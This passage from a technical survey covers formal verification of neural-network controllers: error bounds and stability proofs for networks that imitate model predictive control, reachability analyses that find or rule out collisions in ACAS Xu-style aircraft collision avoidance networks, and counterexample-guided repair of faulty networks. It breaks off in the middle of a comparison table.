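Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistics with a limit on how fast each controller's command can change. Let L be the most by which the source's command changes per unit of change in the state, and L′ the same for the student. These are their *Lipschitz constants*. If the student's error is at most e at a training sample, then at a distance r from that sample it is at most

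e + (L + L′) × r.

A test on a simulated reactor with four states used e = 0.01, L = 3.15, L′ = 3.5 and a tolerance of 0.05. These values require a sample within 0.006 of every state, which took 6.4 million samples. The resulting network was 35 times faster than the optimiser. Its largest error in 16,000 comparisons was 0.00086, so the guaranteed bound is 58 times the largest observed error.

The guarantee depends on L, which was estimated from 10,000 states. If the source's command changes faster than L allows between those states, the bound may fail there. The source can also behave differently on either side of a boundary where one of its limits takes effect. The theorem therefore requires a nearby sample on the same side, which dense sampling alone does not ensure. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the spacing takes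 16 times as many samples.

### The exact worst case

For linear models, a solver can calculate exactly the largest difference between the source's command and the student's. When the cost is quadratic, a plan is optimal if and only if it satisfies a set of linear equations and one either-or condition per limit: either the plan reaches the limit, or relaxing the limit would not lower the cost. Schwan and colleagues represent each either-or condition with a variable that must be 0 or 1, as mixed-integer programming does for each ReLU. The solver can then search for the state in which the two commands differ most.

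They applied this to a power converter with two states, current and voltage, and one command, the share of time a switch is on. They designed the source to tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 nodes on 5,000 samples. The network's largest error was 0.073, which is within that tolerance, so it keeps the converter within its limits and brings it close to the target from every state in which the source can find a plan.

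But the student uses up most of the tolerance, which designers normally need for real disturbances. In this converter, those disturbances come from the switching. Only 0.027 is left for them, and a larger disturbance could invalidate the proof.

Solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network. It also grows with the length of the plan, because each additional step adds constraints. It does not depend directly on the number of states, so a system with many states but few constraints may be easier to check this way than by dense sampling.

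### When the error bound is too strict

A student can control the system well even when its commands differ a lot from the source's. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the student commands −0.7x, again cut off at −1 and 1. At x = 0.83 the source commands −1 and the student only −0.58, an error of 0.42, which is more than twice the tolerance of 0.2. But the student still halves x at every step while x is below 1.43, and above that it gives the same command as the source. It never breaks the limit and keeps getting closer to the target, though more slowly than the source.

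Schwan and colleagues therefore also check how much the student's errors cost. Let J(x) be the cost of the source's best plan from state x, and let c be the part of the cost that falls in the current step. Suppose the best plan that starts with the student's command costs e more than the source's best plan. After that step, c has been paid and the rest of the plan is still available, so

J(next x) ≤ J(x) + e − c.

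If e is always smaller than c by a margin that depends on the state, J falls at every step until the system reaches its target. A function that falls like this is called a *Lyapunov function*. The student can then make large errors where they do little harm.

A second power converter student imitates an ordinary MPC controller without any built-in tolerance. Its largest error is 0.24, on a command that ranges from 0 to 1. Schwan and colleagues still proved that it is stable around the target. The proof covers a smaller region than the one for the tolerant source, and their estimate of the region that is certain to be safe is very conservative. The student ran on an inexpensive microcontroller and computed each command in under 28 microseconds.

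They also compared the cost check with an earlier method by Fabiani and Goulart, which uses the size of the error and how fast it changes. On a simple system with a position and a velocity, the earlier method needs an error below 0.167 to prove that the system gets near its target, and below 0.001 to prove that it converges exactly. The larger networks met the looser requirement, but none met the stricter one. The cost check, which tests directly whether J falls at every step, proved exact convergence for most of the networks, including some very small ones.

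Schwan and colleagues' checks require a linear model, but *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* extends the cost argument to nonlinear systems. The method first corrects the network's plan to stay within the limits, then divides the starting states into smaller and smaller regions to bound the extra cost.

### Proving stability without the source

The source's cost is only one candidate for a Lyapunov function. In *sum-of-squares* methods, a solver looks for a new one that suits the student. Take the student that commands −0.7x and try V(x) = x². When x is below 1.43, the next x is 0.5x, so V falls by

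x² − (0.5x)² = 0.75x²,

which is a square and so cannot be negative. When x is between 1.43 and 4, the next x is 1.2x − 1, and V falls by

x² − (1.2x − 1)² = (1 − 0.2x)(2.2x − 1).

Both factors are positive in this range, and the same argument applies to negative x. This proves, without reference to the source, that the student is stable.

For larger problems, the solver searches for a polynomial V whose decrease it can write as a sum of squares, plus products with expressions known to be positive in the region. The network fits this framework because polynomials can describe a ReLU exactly. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, then y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

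The proof must show that the system never leaves the region, as well as that V falls at every step. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the example next x = 2x, for x between −0.5 and 0.5. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 has a peak at zero, so it falls at every step as x moves away from zero and out of the region.

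Their test case has two states and also appears in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025). One state grows by 5% per step without control, and once it exceeds 2, no permitted command can bring it back. The source is an MPC controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1. They trained the student, which has two hidden layers of five nodes, on 62,500 of the source's commands. They then adjusted its output layer to make the command at the target exactly zero, because otherwise the system would not come to rest there.

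The solver started with a small region around the target and enlarged it over seven rounds, until it could make no further progress. The final region is smaller than the set of states in which the source can find a plan, but it contains some states outside that set. No error bound could cover those states, because the source has no command there for the student to match.

The method requires a polynomial model of the system, so it cannot be applied directly to Hertneck and colleagues' reactor, whose equations contain an exponential. The optimisation problems also grow quickly, and Detailleur and colleagues leave larger networks to future work. Deciding whether a system is stable is also NP-hard in general, even if the controller has only one neuron.

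| Method | What it proves | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs, Hertneck and colleagues | safe from at least 99% of random starting states, with 99% confidence | the slow source must compute a command at every state the student visits |
| Dense samples, Alsmeier and colleagues | error within tolerance, if the limits on the rate of change are right | number of samples grows exponentially with number of states |
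| Largest error, Schwan and colleagues | safe wherever the source can find a plan | linear model and a source with built-in tolerance |
| Extra cost, Schwan and colleagues | stable around the target, even with large errors | linear model and a harder optimisation problem |
| Sum of squares, Detailleur and colleagues | stable in a region that the solver finds | polynomial model; example has ten hidden nodes |

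With any of these methods, a failed check does not prove that the student is unsafe. The search for the largest error is then the most informative method because it returns the state where that error occurs. For the student with an error of 0.24, that state was a current of zero and a voltage of 6.79, close to the limit of 7. Engineers can run both controllers from such a state to see whether the error matters, and add more training samples around it if it does.

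## When does a disagreement make the controlled system unsafe?

Networks often disagree with the tables they replace. Boniol and colleagues compared networks with the ACAS Xu tables state by state and found that, in states that call for a manoeuvre, the advisories matched only about 57% to 70% of the time. This comparison is open-loop, so it can't show which mismatches lead to a collision.

A single wrong advisory often does little harm. Suppose an aircraft flying at 200 ft per second makes a weak right turn by mistake for one second, then a weak left turn for one second to restore its heading. It ends up about 5 ft to the side of its original path. If the same wrong advisory lasts a full minute, the aircraft turns through 90 degrees and moves about 7,600 ft sideways.

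Bak and Tran found an encounter in which a long run of mild advisories causes a collision. The ownship flies at 114 ft per second. An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind and slightly to the left at 1,100 ft per second. From their starting positions and speeds, one can calculate that the intruder would pass about 4,300 ft away if the ownship simply flew straight on. The ACAS Xu networks advise the following instead:

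| Time | Distance | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | clear of conflict |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | weak right |
| 30 s | 31,859 ft | weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | strong right |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | weak right |
| 61 s | 254 ft | near mid-air collision |

All 54 advisories from the seventh second on are right turns, and together they carry the ownship into the intruder's path. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties covers any of the states in which these advisories are issued.

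Finding such encounters, or proving that none exist, requires *reachability analysis*, which calculates the set of states that the aircraft and the network can reach together. The calculation can run forwards from the start of an encounter or backwards from a collision.

### Forwards from the start of the encounter

Suppose an ownship has two seconds before an intruder passes, and by then it must be at least 170 ft above or below the intruder's altitude. Its controller climbs at 100 ft per second if the ownship is level with the intruder or higher, and descends at 100 ft per second if it is lower. This controller is safe because the ownship always ends up at least 200 ft above or below the intruder.

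A forward analysis divides the altitudes into cells, for example 100 ft tall, with one cell from −50 to 50 ft. A verifier determines which advisories the controller can give in each cell. In the middle cell it can give both climb and descend, so the analysis allows either at every point in the cell. The analysis therefore includes an ownship that starts at −50 ft and climbs, although the real controller would have it descend. That ownship reaches 50 ft after one second and 150 ft after two, which is too close, so the proof fails. With cells 50 ft tall, the worst case starts at −25 ft and ends at 175 ft, and the proof succeeds.

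Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this method to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, each with five layers of 25 nodes. The analysis went as follows:

1. Divide the possible encounters into 74.1 million cells, with the smallest cells around the collision zone and the areas that lead to it.
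2. For each cell and each network, ask a verifier which of the five advisories the network can give. This took 14.8 billion questions and 227 processor-hours.
3. Start with every cell in which the aircraft are 80 seconds from losing vertical separation.
4. For each cell and each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region. Also mark the cells at the edge of sensor range, because an intruder can appear there at any time.
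5. Repeat step 4 until it marks a collision cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and the aircraft never came closer than 1,046 ft. Since further steps would reproduce the same set, the networks prevent near mid-air collisions however long the encounter lasts.

The guarantee assumes that the ownship always flies at 200 ft per second and the intruder at 185, that the intruder flies straight, and that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. Relaxing the turn-rate assumption slightly made a collision reachable in the analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. When they allowed for position errors of 5%, the verifier took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. Many cells then allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the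 analysis couldn't rule out an ownship that keeps reversing its turn until it collides. These failures don't show that the networks are unsafe, because the collisions may exist only in the over-approximation.

The same study proved VerticalCAS safe against an intruder in level flight, using 653,600 cells and 5.5 processor-hours. This proof allows more variation, since the pilot's acceleration may differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft per second squared. The nine VerticalCAS networks give a different advisory from their table in about 5% of its states, but none of these disagreements can cause a near mid-air collision under the proof's assumptions. With a pilot delay of three seconds, however, collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advice before the pilot acted on it. Adding a rule against second reversals restored the proof.

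For ACAS Xu itself, forward analysis has covered only selected encounters. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues examined ten, all with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. One of their tools allowed the ownship's starting position to vary by up to 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. All ten encounters were safe, but none paired a very slow ownship with an intruder near the speed of sound, as the tail chase does. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* also applies forward analysis to the 45 networks, but according to Bak and Tran it covers only small sets of starting states.

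### Backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran work backward from collisions to find how the aircraft could have reached them. They avoid the need for a verifier by rounding the aircraft's state before it enters the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. The method works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few input variables.

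1. **Divide up the collisions.** The first search used squares of 500 ft for position, steps of 100 ft per second for speed and steps of 1.5 degrees for heading. Together with the five possible previous advisories and the choice between level flight and changing vertical separation, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. **Go back one second.** Each piece specifies the advisory that the ownship has just followed. The equations of motion for that second are then linear, and the program can reverse them exactly.
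3. **Run the networks.** Which network gave that advisory depends on the advisory before it, so there are five candidates. The program runs each of them on every rounded state in the earlier region, and keeps the states in which the network really gives the advisory that the ownship followed.
4. **Repeat.** The search ends if no states are left, which means that the rounded system cannot reach this collision. It also ends if the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, because the system is inactive at that distance. In that case the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
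5. **Replay.** The program picks a starting state from this encounter and runs the original networks on it without rounding. If the aircraft now avoid each other, it makes the rounding finer and searches again.

The two-second example shows why the replay is necessary. If the controller rounds altitudes to the nearest 100 ft, it treats −40 ft as zero and climbs. The ownship ends at 160 ft, which is too close. Without rounding, the controller descends from −40 ft to −240 ft, so the replay contains no violation. Rounding to the nearest 50 ft turns −40 ft into −50 ft, which also avoids the violation.

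Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system. A proof for the rounded system doesn't apply to the original networks. However, an aircraft could use the rounded version, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier.

### What the backward search found

The assumptions favoured the networks. Sensors were perfect, the ownship followed every advisory at once and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed them in the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

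| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | ownship turns right as soon as the intruder is in range, and still collides |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | ownship turns into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | ownship keeps turning right until the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the collision |

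The third encounter barely counts under the 500 ft limit. It is the only one of the four in which vertical separation changes.

Most of the unsafe encounters had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. With finer rounding, they proved the rounded system safe in 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. But the analysis checks the distance only once per second, so a collision could happen between checks. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft per second can cross the 1,000 ft collision zone in 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran say standard techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

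They also ran their method at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft per second, using the larger ACAS Xu networks. The proof took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours. That is about a hundredth of the 227 processor-hours the forward analysis took, but the proof covers only the rounded system.

Random simulation is much worse at finding these collisions. Bak and Tran drew starting states uniformly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each type of flight:

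| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest ownship speed in any collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest ownship speed found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters with changing vertical separation means seven collisions in 150 million such encounters. If collisions occur independently, the chance that a single batch contains none is e^(−0.07), or about 93%.

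The averages are a poor guide to how often such collisions would happen in real traffic, where few intruders fly near the speed of sound. But real intruders also turn. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million encounters in level flight for each type of intruder, again over the full range of speeds and headings. About 8 encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with between about 410 and 600 when it turned at a constant rate. Sheikhi and Bak believe current tools cannot fully verify the system, even for an intruder that flies straight.

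### A guarantee without a time limit

A third approach checks one decision at a time instead of following the whole encounter, using a rule strong enough to guarantee safety forever. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* with a car approaching a slower car in front. Suppose the car can brake at 10 m/s² and makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. If it closes the gap at speed v, it needs a distance of v²/20 to stop closing, so a state is recoverable if the gap is at least that large. The rule is that every decision must lead to another recoverable state.

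At a gap of 23 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 20 m. If it holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 21 m, which is still enough. If it accelerates by 10 m/s², the gap shrinks to 20.95 m and the closing speed rises to 21 m/s, which requires 22.05 m. The rule therefore forbids accelerating. If a network obeys the rule in every recoverable state, each decision leaves the car in another recoverable state, so the car remains safe indefinitely.

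Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving such rules about moving systems. Once someone has proved a rule, a verifier only has to check that the network obeys it. Checking this is again difficult because the rules contain curves, such as v², and complicated combinations of conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight segments and check each apparent counterexample against the exact rule. For one collision avoidance network, their method needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a simple conversion of the rule could have produced up to 39 trillion separate cases.

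They applied it to VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 nodes, using a rule that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for the airliner version of ACAS X. The intruder flies level, and between 6 and 40 seconds remain before a possible collision. The result depends on the previous advisory, which determines the network in use:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not climb", "do not descend" | safe | about 20 minutes |
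| The six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours |

The times for the six unsafe networks include the time spent listing every region of counterexamples. Each network has between 5,259 and 49,428 of these regions. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The network then advises descending at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

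Two safe networks aren't enough to make the system safe, because after an advisory to climb or descend, one of the six unsafe networks chooses the next advisory. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict", the most common unsafe advisory in Julian and colleagues' own check of VerticalCAS. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples when the intruder was allowed to climb or descend.

These results need not conflict with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe, because the two studies examined different networks and addressed different questions. Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed the networks' behavior forward from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues check every recoverable state, including some that may never arise in flight, so a positive result holds however the aircraft reached its present state.

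### Meeting in the middle

Forward and backward reachability analysis both get harder as the number of steps grows. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, work forwards for most of the steps and backwards for the last few, then compare the two sets where they meet.

To prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, the backward set must contain every state that *might* lead there, even if it also contains some that don't. To prove that a system reaches its goal, the set must contain only states that are *certain* to lead there, even if it misses some. To keep the first kind of set from growing needlessly, FABRIC calculates it for the whole operating range, uses the result as a new, smaller range, and repeats. For a model of an aircraft's rotation, this made the set about 200 times smaller.

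The tested controllers are networks that imitate model predictive control, so they are distilled controllers. The times below are for the largest network in each test. Forward analysis on its own answers both questions in one run, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so FABRIC's times are the sums of two runs.

| System | Simulated time | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 s | 3 s | 26 s |
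| Car | 10 s | 49 min | 13 min |
| Rotating aircraft | 1 s | 2.0 h | 4.1 h |

FABRIC is faster than forward analysis for the car, which has the longest sequence at 50 steps, but slower in the other two tests. If the analysis only has to check whether the rotating aircraft avoids the unsafe region, FABRIC takes 1.2 hours and is also faster than forward analysis.

The starting states cover very little compared with the ACAS Xu and HorizontalCAS studies. The car starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, within an area 24 units wide, and its heading and speed vary by only 0.01. The following table compares what each analysis covers:

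| Analysis | Starting states | Duration | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS, forwards | all positions and headings, one pair of speeds | unlimited | 227 processor-hours |
| ACAS Xu, backwards | all positions, headings and speeds | unlimited | usually under a minute to find a collision |
| Rounded ACAS Xu, backwards | same, but with a fast ownship | unlimited, with one check per second | 32 minutes on a large server |
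| VerticalCAS, differential dynamic logic | all recoverable states, level intruder | unlimited | 28 hours for eight networks |
| FABRIC | a small box | 1 to 10 seconds | 17 seconds to 4 hours |

### Did the compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran show that the neural network compression of ACAS Xu is unsafe, but they did not run the original table on the same encounters. The table might have led to some of the same collisions.

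The table is designed to allow some collision risk in return for fewer alerts, but under reachability analysis, a system is unsafe if any collision is possible. Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume more predictable aircraft than the table's designers did, because otherwise the proof would probably fail. They later obtained more robust HorizontalCAS networks by reducing the table's penalty for alerts and retraining. The networks' small safety margin therefore came at least partly from the table.

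In the immediate-alert case, Bak and Tran suggest that the system's range of 60,760 ft may be too short, which would be a limit inherited from the original design. But the geometry of the encounter suggests that the problem was the direction of the turn. A steady weak left turn from the first alert would have kept the ownship more than 2,700 ft from the intruder's line of flight, so there was enough time to avoid the collision. Determining whether the wrong turn came from the source would require the table's advisory in that state.

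The slow-intruder case looks more like an error introduced by the compression. The advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, directly behind the ownship, so a consistent table would hold the same scores for both. The network receives them as two numbers at opposite ends of its input range and may output very different scores for them. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

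The evidence for VerticalCAS is equally incomplete. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin and colleagues had already found the original ACAS X design unsafe under a similar rule. The six failing networks may therefore have learned some of their errors from the table they were trained on, but that was the VerticalCAS table, which differs from the original ACAS X table.

Julian and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in a simulation study, and concluded that the networks can replace the table without degrading performance. But the published collision rates don't show which collisions occurred only with the networks, so this conclusion is compatible with Bak and Tran's results.

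Probabilities would allow a stricter comparison than simulated rates. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper limit on the chance of a collision from each cell. Collision cells get a probability of one. For any other cell, the method calculates a risk for each advisory the network can give there. It weights the aircraft's possible responses by their probability and assumes that each response leads to the worst cell it can reach. The cell gets the highest of these risks. Suppose one advisory has a 90% chance of leading to a region with a worst-case risk of 0.001 and a 10% chance of leading to a region with a worst-case risk of 0.02. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. If the network can also give an advisory with a risk of 0.005 in the same cell, the cell gets 0.005. The same calculation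 should work for a table, whose advisories are easier to determine. But two upper limits can't show which controller is safer unless the limit for one is below a known risk for the other.

Engineers can test a known collision more simply by looking up the table's advisory at each step of the network's flight. If the advisories always match, following the table would have led to the same collision, so the network inherited the fault. If they differ at some step, engineers can rerun the flight from there using the table and check whether the aircraft still collide. The tail chase requires 61 lookups. The obstacle is access to the right table, since the ACAS Xu tables were not public when Julian and Kochenderfer wrote, and those that Boniol and colleagues used differ from the one the networks learned from. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS avoid this problem because the published code generates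 both the tables and the networks.

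## How is a faulty network repaired, and what can the repair break?

When a solver finds an input on which a network fails, engineers usually retrain the network with that input among its examples. This gives a loop:

1. Ask a verifier whether the network satisfies the specification. If it does, stop.
2. If not, collect one or more counterexamples.
3. Label each counterexample with the output the network should have given.
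4. Add the labelled inputs to the training data, retrain the network and go back to step 1.

This repair loop is similar to DAgger, but its inputs come from a verifier instead of from running the student, and its labels can come from the specification instead of the source.

### Labels that contradict each other

Labeling a counterexample with the source's action restores the network's fidelity to the source. If that action obeys the specification, the same label also restores compliance. This is the case for property 8, which the ACAS Xu table satisfies and one of the networks violates. If the source's action breaks the specification, restoring compliance requires a label from the specification instead, and the repaired network will then differ from the source at that point.

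Suppose an intruder is close and straight ahead, and the rule forbids "clear of conflict". The table nevertheless gives "clear of conflict" the lowest cost, and the student has copied it. The two possible labels are:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the source | **0.10** | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Label from the specification | 0.20 | **0.15** | 0.40 |

Training on the source's label teaches the student the same mistake again. The label from the specification is instead the smallest correction that puts a permitted advisory ahead by 0.05.

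If the training data contain both labels equally often, a network that minimises the mean squared error returns their average, 0.15 for "clear of conflict" and 0.20 for "weak left", and still breaks the rule. The corrected labels have to outnumber the source's by more than three to one before the network chooses "weak left". Removing the source's label at this one input would not end the disagreement between the labels, because the neighbouring states in the table still carry the source's labels and the network is continuous.

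The rule also leaves the direction of the turn open. The smallest correction selects the second-ranked advisory, which may be the wrong turn if the ranking comes from the faulty network's scores. Engineers who have the table could instead use the advisory it ranks highest among those the rule permits, which stays as close to the source policy as possible.

### What the conflict costs in practice

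In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, Muraro trained 40 networks on the HorizontalCAS table and ran the loop on them, checking eight rules that closely resemble the ACAS Xu properties. For each counterexample, Muraro calculated the smallest change to the five scores that satisfies the rule, made ten slightly different versions of the result, and added them to the table's data. The network then trained once on all the data before the next check. Each round took a few seconds, and the loop ended with every rule proved for every network.

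| Rule | Average rounds | Average loss of fidelity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Intruder far away on the left: "clear of conflict" | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| Intruder far away and ahead: "clear of conflict" | 6.7 | 1.18 |
| Intruder nearby on the right, after "weak right": "strong left" | 44.4 | 2.02 |
| Intruder nearby on the left, after "weak left": "strong right" | 45.1 | 1.31 |

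Networks that already satisfied the rule for a faraway intruder on the left don't count towards its averages.

The last two rules conflict with the table, and they took by far the most rounds, probably because training on the table's labels kept moving the networks back toward the table's outputs. The size of their regions doesn't explain the extra rounds. The rule for a faraway intruder on the left took only 3.3 rounds, though it covers equally wide ranges of direction and heading and a much wider range of distances.

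Most of the lost fidelity lies outside the regions that the repairs were meant to change. The first rule's region occupies about one part in 15 million of a network's input space by volume, so changes inside it can't account for a loss of 0.87 points. Retraining adjusts all the weights, and the same weights determine the output everywhere. Retraining the networks for the same number of rounds without counterexamples would show how much of the loss comes from the new labels and how much from retraining itself.

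Muraro also enforced six of the rules together on all 40 networks, leaving out the two that conflict with the table. This took 13.9 rounds on average and lowered fidelity by 1.29 points, but one network's fidelity fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. The repairs for the other two rules started from the original networks, not the repaired ones, so none of the 16 networks used after a weak turn has a version proven to satisfy all seven rules that apply to it.

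Where the table and the rule disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. Julian and Kochenderfer used a closed-loop analysis to prove that their HorizontalCAS networks avoid collisions at the aircraft speeds Muraro used. Those networks imitate the same kind of table, so they may well break the two rules and still be safe. The proof doesn't cover a retrained network, which could satisfy every rule about single decisions and still cause a collision that the original network avoided.

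### Repairing the ACAS Xu networks

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, do without labels from the specification. They turn each rule into a function that is negative wherever the network breaks it. For property 2, under which "clear of conflict" must never have the highest cost, the function is the highest cost among the other advisories minus the cost of "clear of conflict". An optimiser looks for inputs where this function is as low as possible, and training then minimises

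ordinary loss + μ × (size of the violation at the counterexample).

The weight μ starts at 1 and doubles for as long as the violation persists. Once the network satisfies the rule at that input, the penalty is zero and the ordinary loss alone determines which of the permitted outputs the network learns. When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the whole region. The optimiser is fast but can miss violations, and if the verifier finds any, the network goes through another round of repair.

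The test had 36 cases from the ACAS Xu networks, each with a limit of three hours. SpecRepair repaired 28 of them. A competing method, nRepair, repaired 29 but changed the networks much more:

| | SpecRepair | nRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 28 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Same advisory as before the repair (median) | 99.5% | 87.6% |
| Average change in the costs (median) | 0.1 | 1,996 |
| Running time (median) | 573 s | 10 s |

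nRepair only tries to preserve the best action in each state, so its networks may choose badly once ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states.

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes concern property 2. Katz and colleagues had found that 35 networks violate this property, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The repairs show that the method works, but they removed behaviour that did not need fixing. In the one case that tested property 8 alone, where the network does depart from its table, SpecRepair timed out and nRepair's result was inconclusive. SpecRepair also timed out when enforcing properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together on that network.

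In 2017, Katz and colleagues named retraining as the remedy, but the version of the network that other researchers used in 2021 still violated property 8.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not have the table, so they sampled inputs uniformly and compared each repaired network with the faulty one. This comparison still limits how much the repair could have changed fidelity to the table. If two networks give the same advisory on 99.5% of inputs, their fidelity to any third policy differs by at most 0.5 percentage points on the same distribution of inputs. But uniform sampling rarely produces a close encounter, so a repair could ruin the network's behaviour in, for example, the tiny region of property 3 without affecting the 99.5% figure.

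### Why the loop may never end

Each round of repair removes the counterexamples found so far, but the verifier may keep finding new ones. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and returns θ − x. The output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, so θ must be at least 1. Each repair picks the θ closest to zero that removes all the counterexamples found so far.

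Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6. The repair sets θ to 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3 in turn, and the repair sets θ to each value. If the counterexamples continue in this way, both they and θ approach 1/2 without reaching it, and the loop never ends. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, x = 1, a single repair would have been enough.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU nodes if the verifier returns the worst counterexample. For these models, the worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of the input region, and a region has a finite number of corners. In a network with several layers, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the region and may move whenever the weights change. They construct a network for which the loop never ends even with the worst counterexamples,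 but the rule for that network covers an unbounded input region. They leave open whether the loop always ends for networks with bounded regions, as in the ACAS Xu properties.

In experiments, stopping at any counterexample did not cause this problem. On 34 ACAS Xu cases, looking for the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, but each search took so much longer that the loop was slower overall in most cases. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had reported that the worst counterexamples led to more successful repairs. The two findings are compatible because the later one is mainly about speed.

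### Editing the weights with a guarantee

Retraining can run for hours and fail without showing whether a repair exists. Another approach calculates the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the rule, which is very hard for an ordinary network. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested a method that calculates this change directly with a verifier, and the method ran out of time on every ACAS Xu case.

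Repairing a ReLU network is difficult because changing a weight can alter both the slope of the function and the points at which nodes switch on and off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy determines which nodes are on, and the second uses those decisions to compute the output. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the switching points stay fixed and the output at any input depends linearly on the changes. Finding the smallest change is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the program has no solution, changing that layer alone cannot repair the network.

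This also works for whole regions. Between switching points the network is linear, so if both ends of a straight piece satisfy a linear rule, everything between them does too. The three-node function shows how:

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.6).

Suppose the output must be at most 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1, and the repair can change only the weights 10, −20 and 10. Checking x = 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 is enough. Of these, only x = 0.5 breaks the rule, with an output of 1. The smallest repair lowers the first weight from 10 to 5, which reduces that output to 0.5.

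The rule now holds everywhere, but the repair has changed the output at x = 1 from 0 to 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = −3. The original function was right at every grid point, including this one. Changing the weights as little as possible can still change the behaviour more than necessary. Engineers can require the output at x = 1 to stay zero. The smallest repair then also changes the second weight from −20 to −14. This corrects the output at x = 1, but the output at x = 0.6, originally 0, is now −0.4.

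Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their method to the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but for a network of this size their program can find the linear pieces only in one or two dimensions, so they repaired the network on ten flat slices through the region. Property 8 permits two advisories, and a linear program can't express that choice, so they used as the label whichever of the two the faulty student network ranked higher.

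They compared the result with fine-tuning, which means retraining only on a small set of examples, in this case points from the same slices:

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
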